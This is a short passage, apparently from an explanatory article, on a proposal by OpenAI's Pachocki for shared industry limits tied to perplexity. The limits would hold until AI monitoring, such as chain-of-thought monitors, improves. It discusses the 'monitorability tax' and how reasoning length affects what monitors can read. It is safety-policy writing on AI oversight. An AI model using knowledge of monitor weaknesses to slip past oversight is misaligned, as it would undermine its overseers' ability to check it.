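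If only one company accepts the monitorability tax, its rivals gain an advantage. In November 2026, Pachocki proposed that developers agree on common limits and not cross them until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (lower is better). The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that he expects current methods of auditing alignment to get worse. No other developer is known to have agreed to the limits, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026).

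According to Pachocki's post, one weakness of a limit on perplexity is that developers could keep advancing under it, because written reasoning makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity. This may be partly an advantage for oversight. A developer who could not lower perplexity further would have a reason to use longer reasoning instead of larger pretraining runs, and in OpenAI's 2025 experiment, longer reasoning gave a monitor more to read than larger pretraining runs did.
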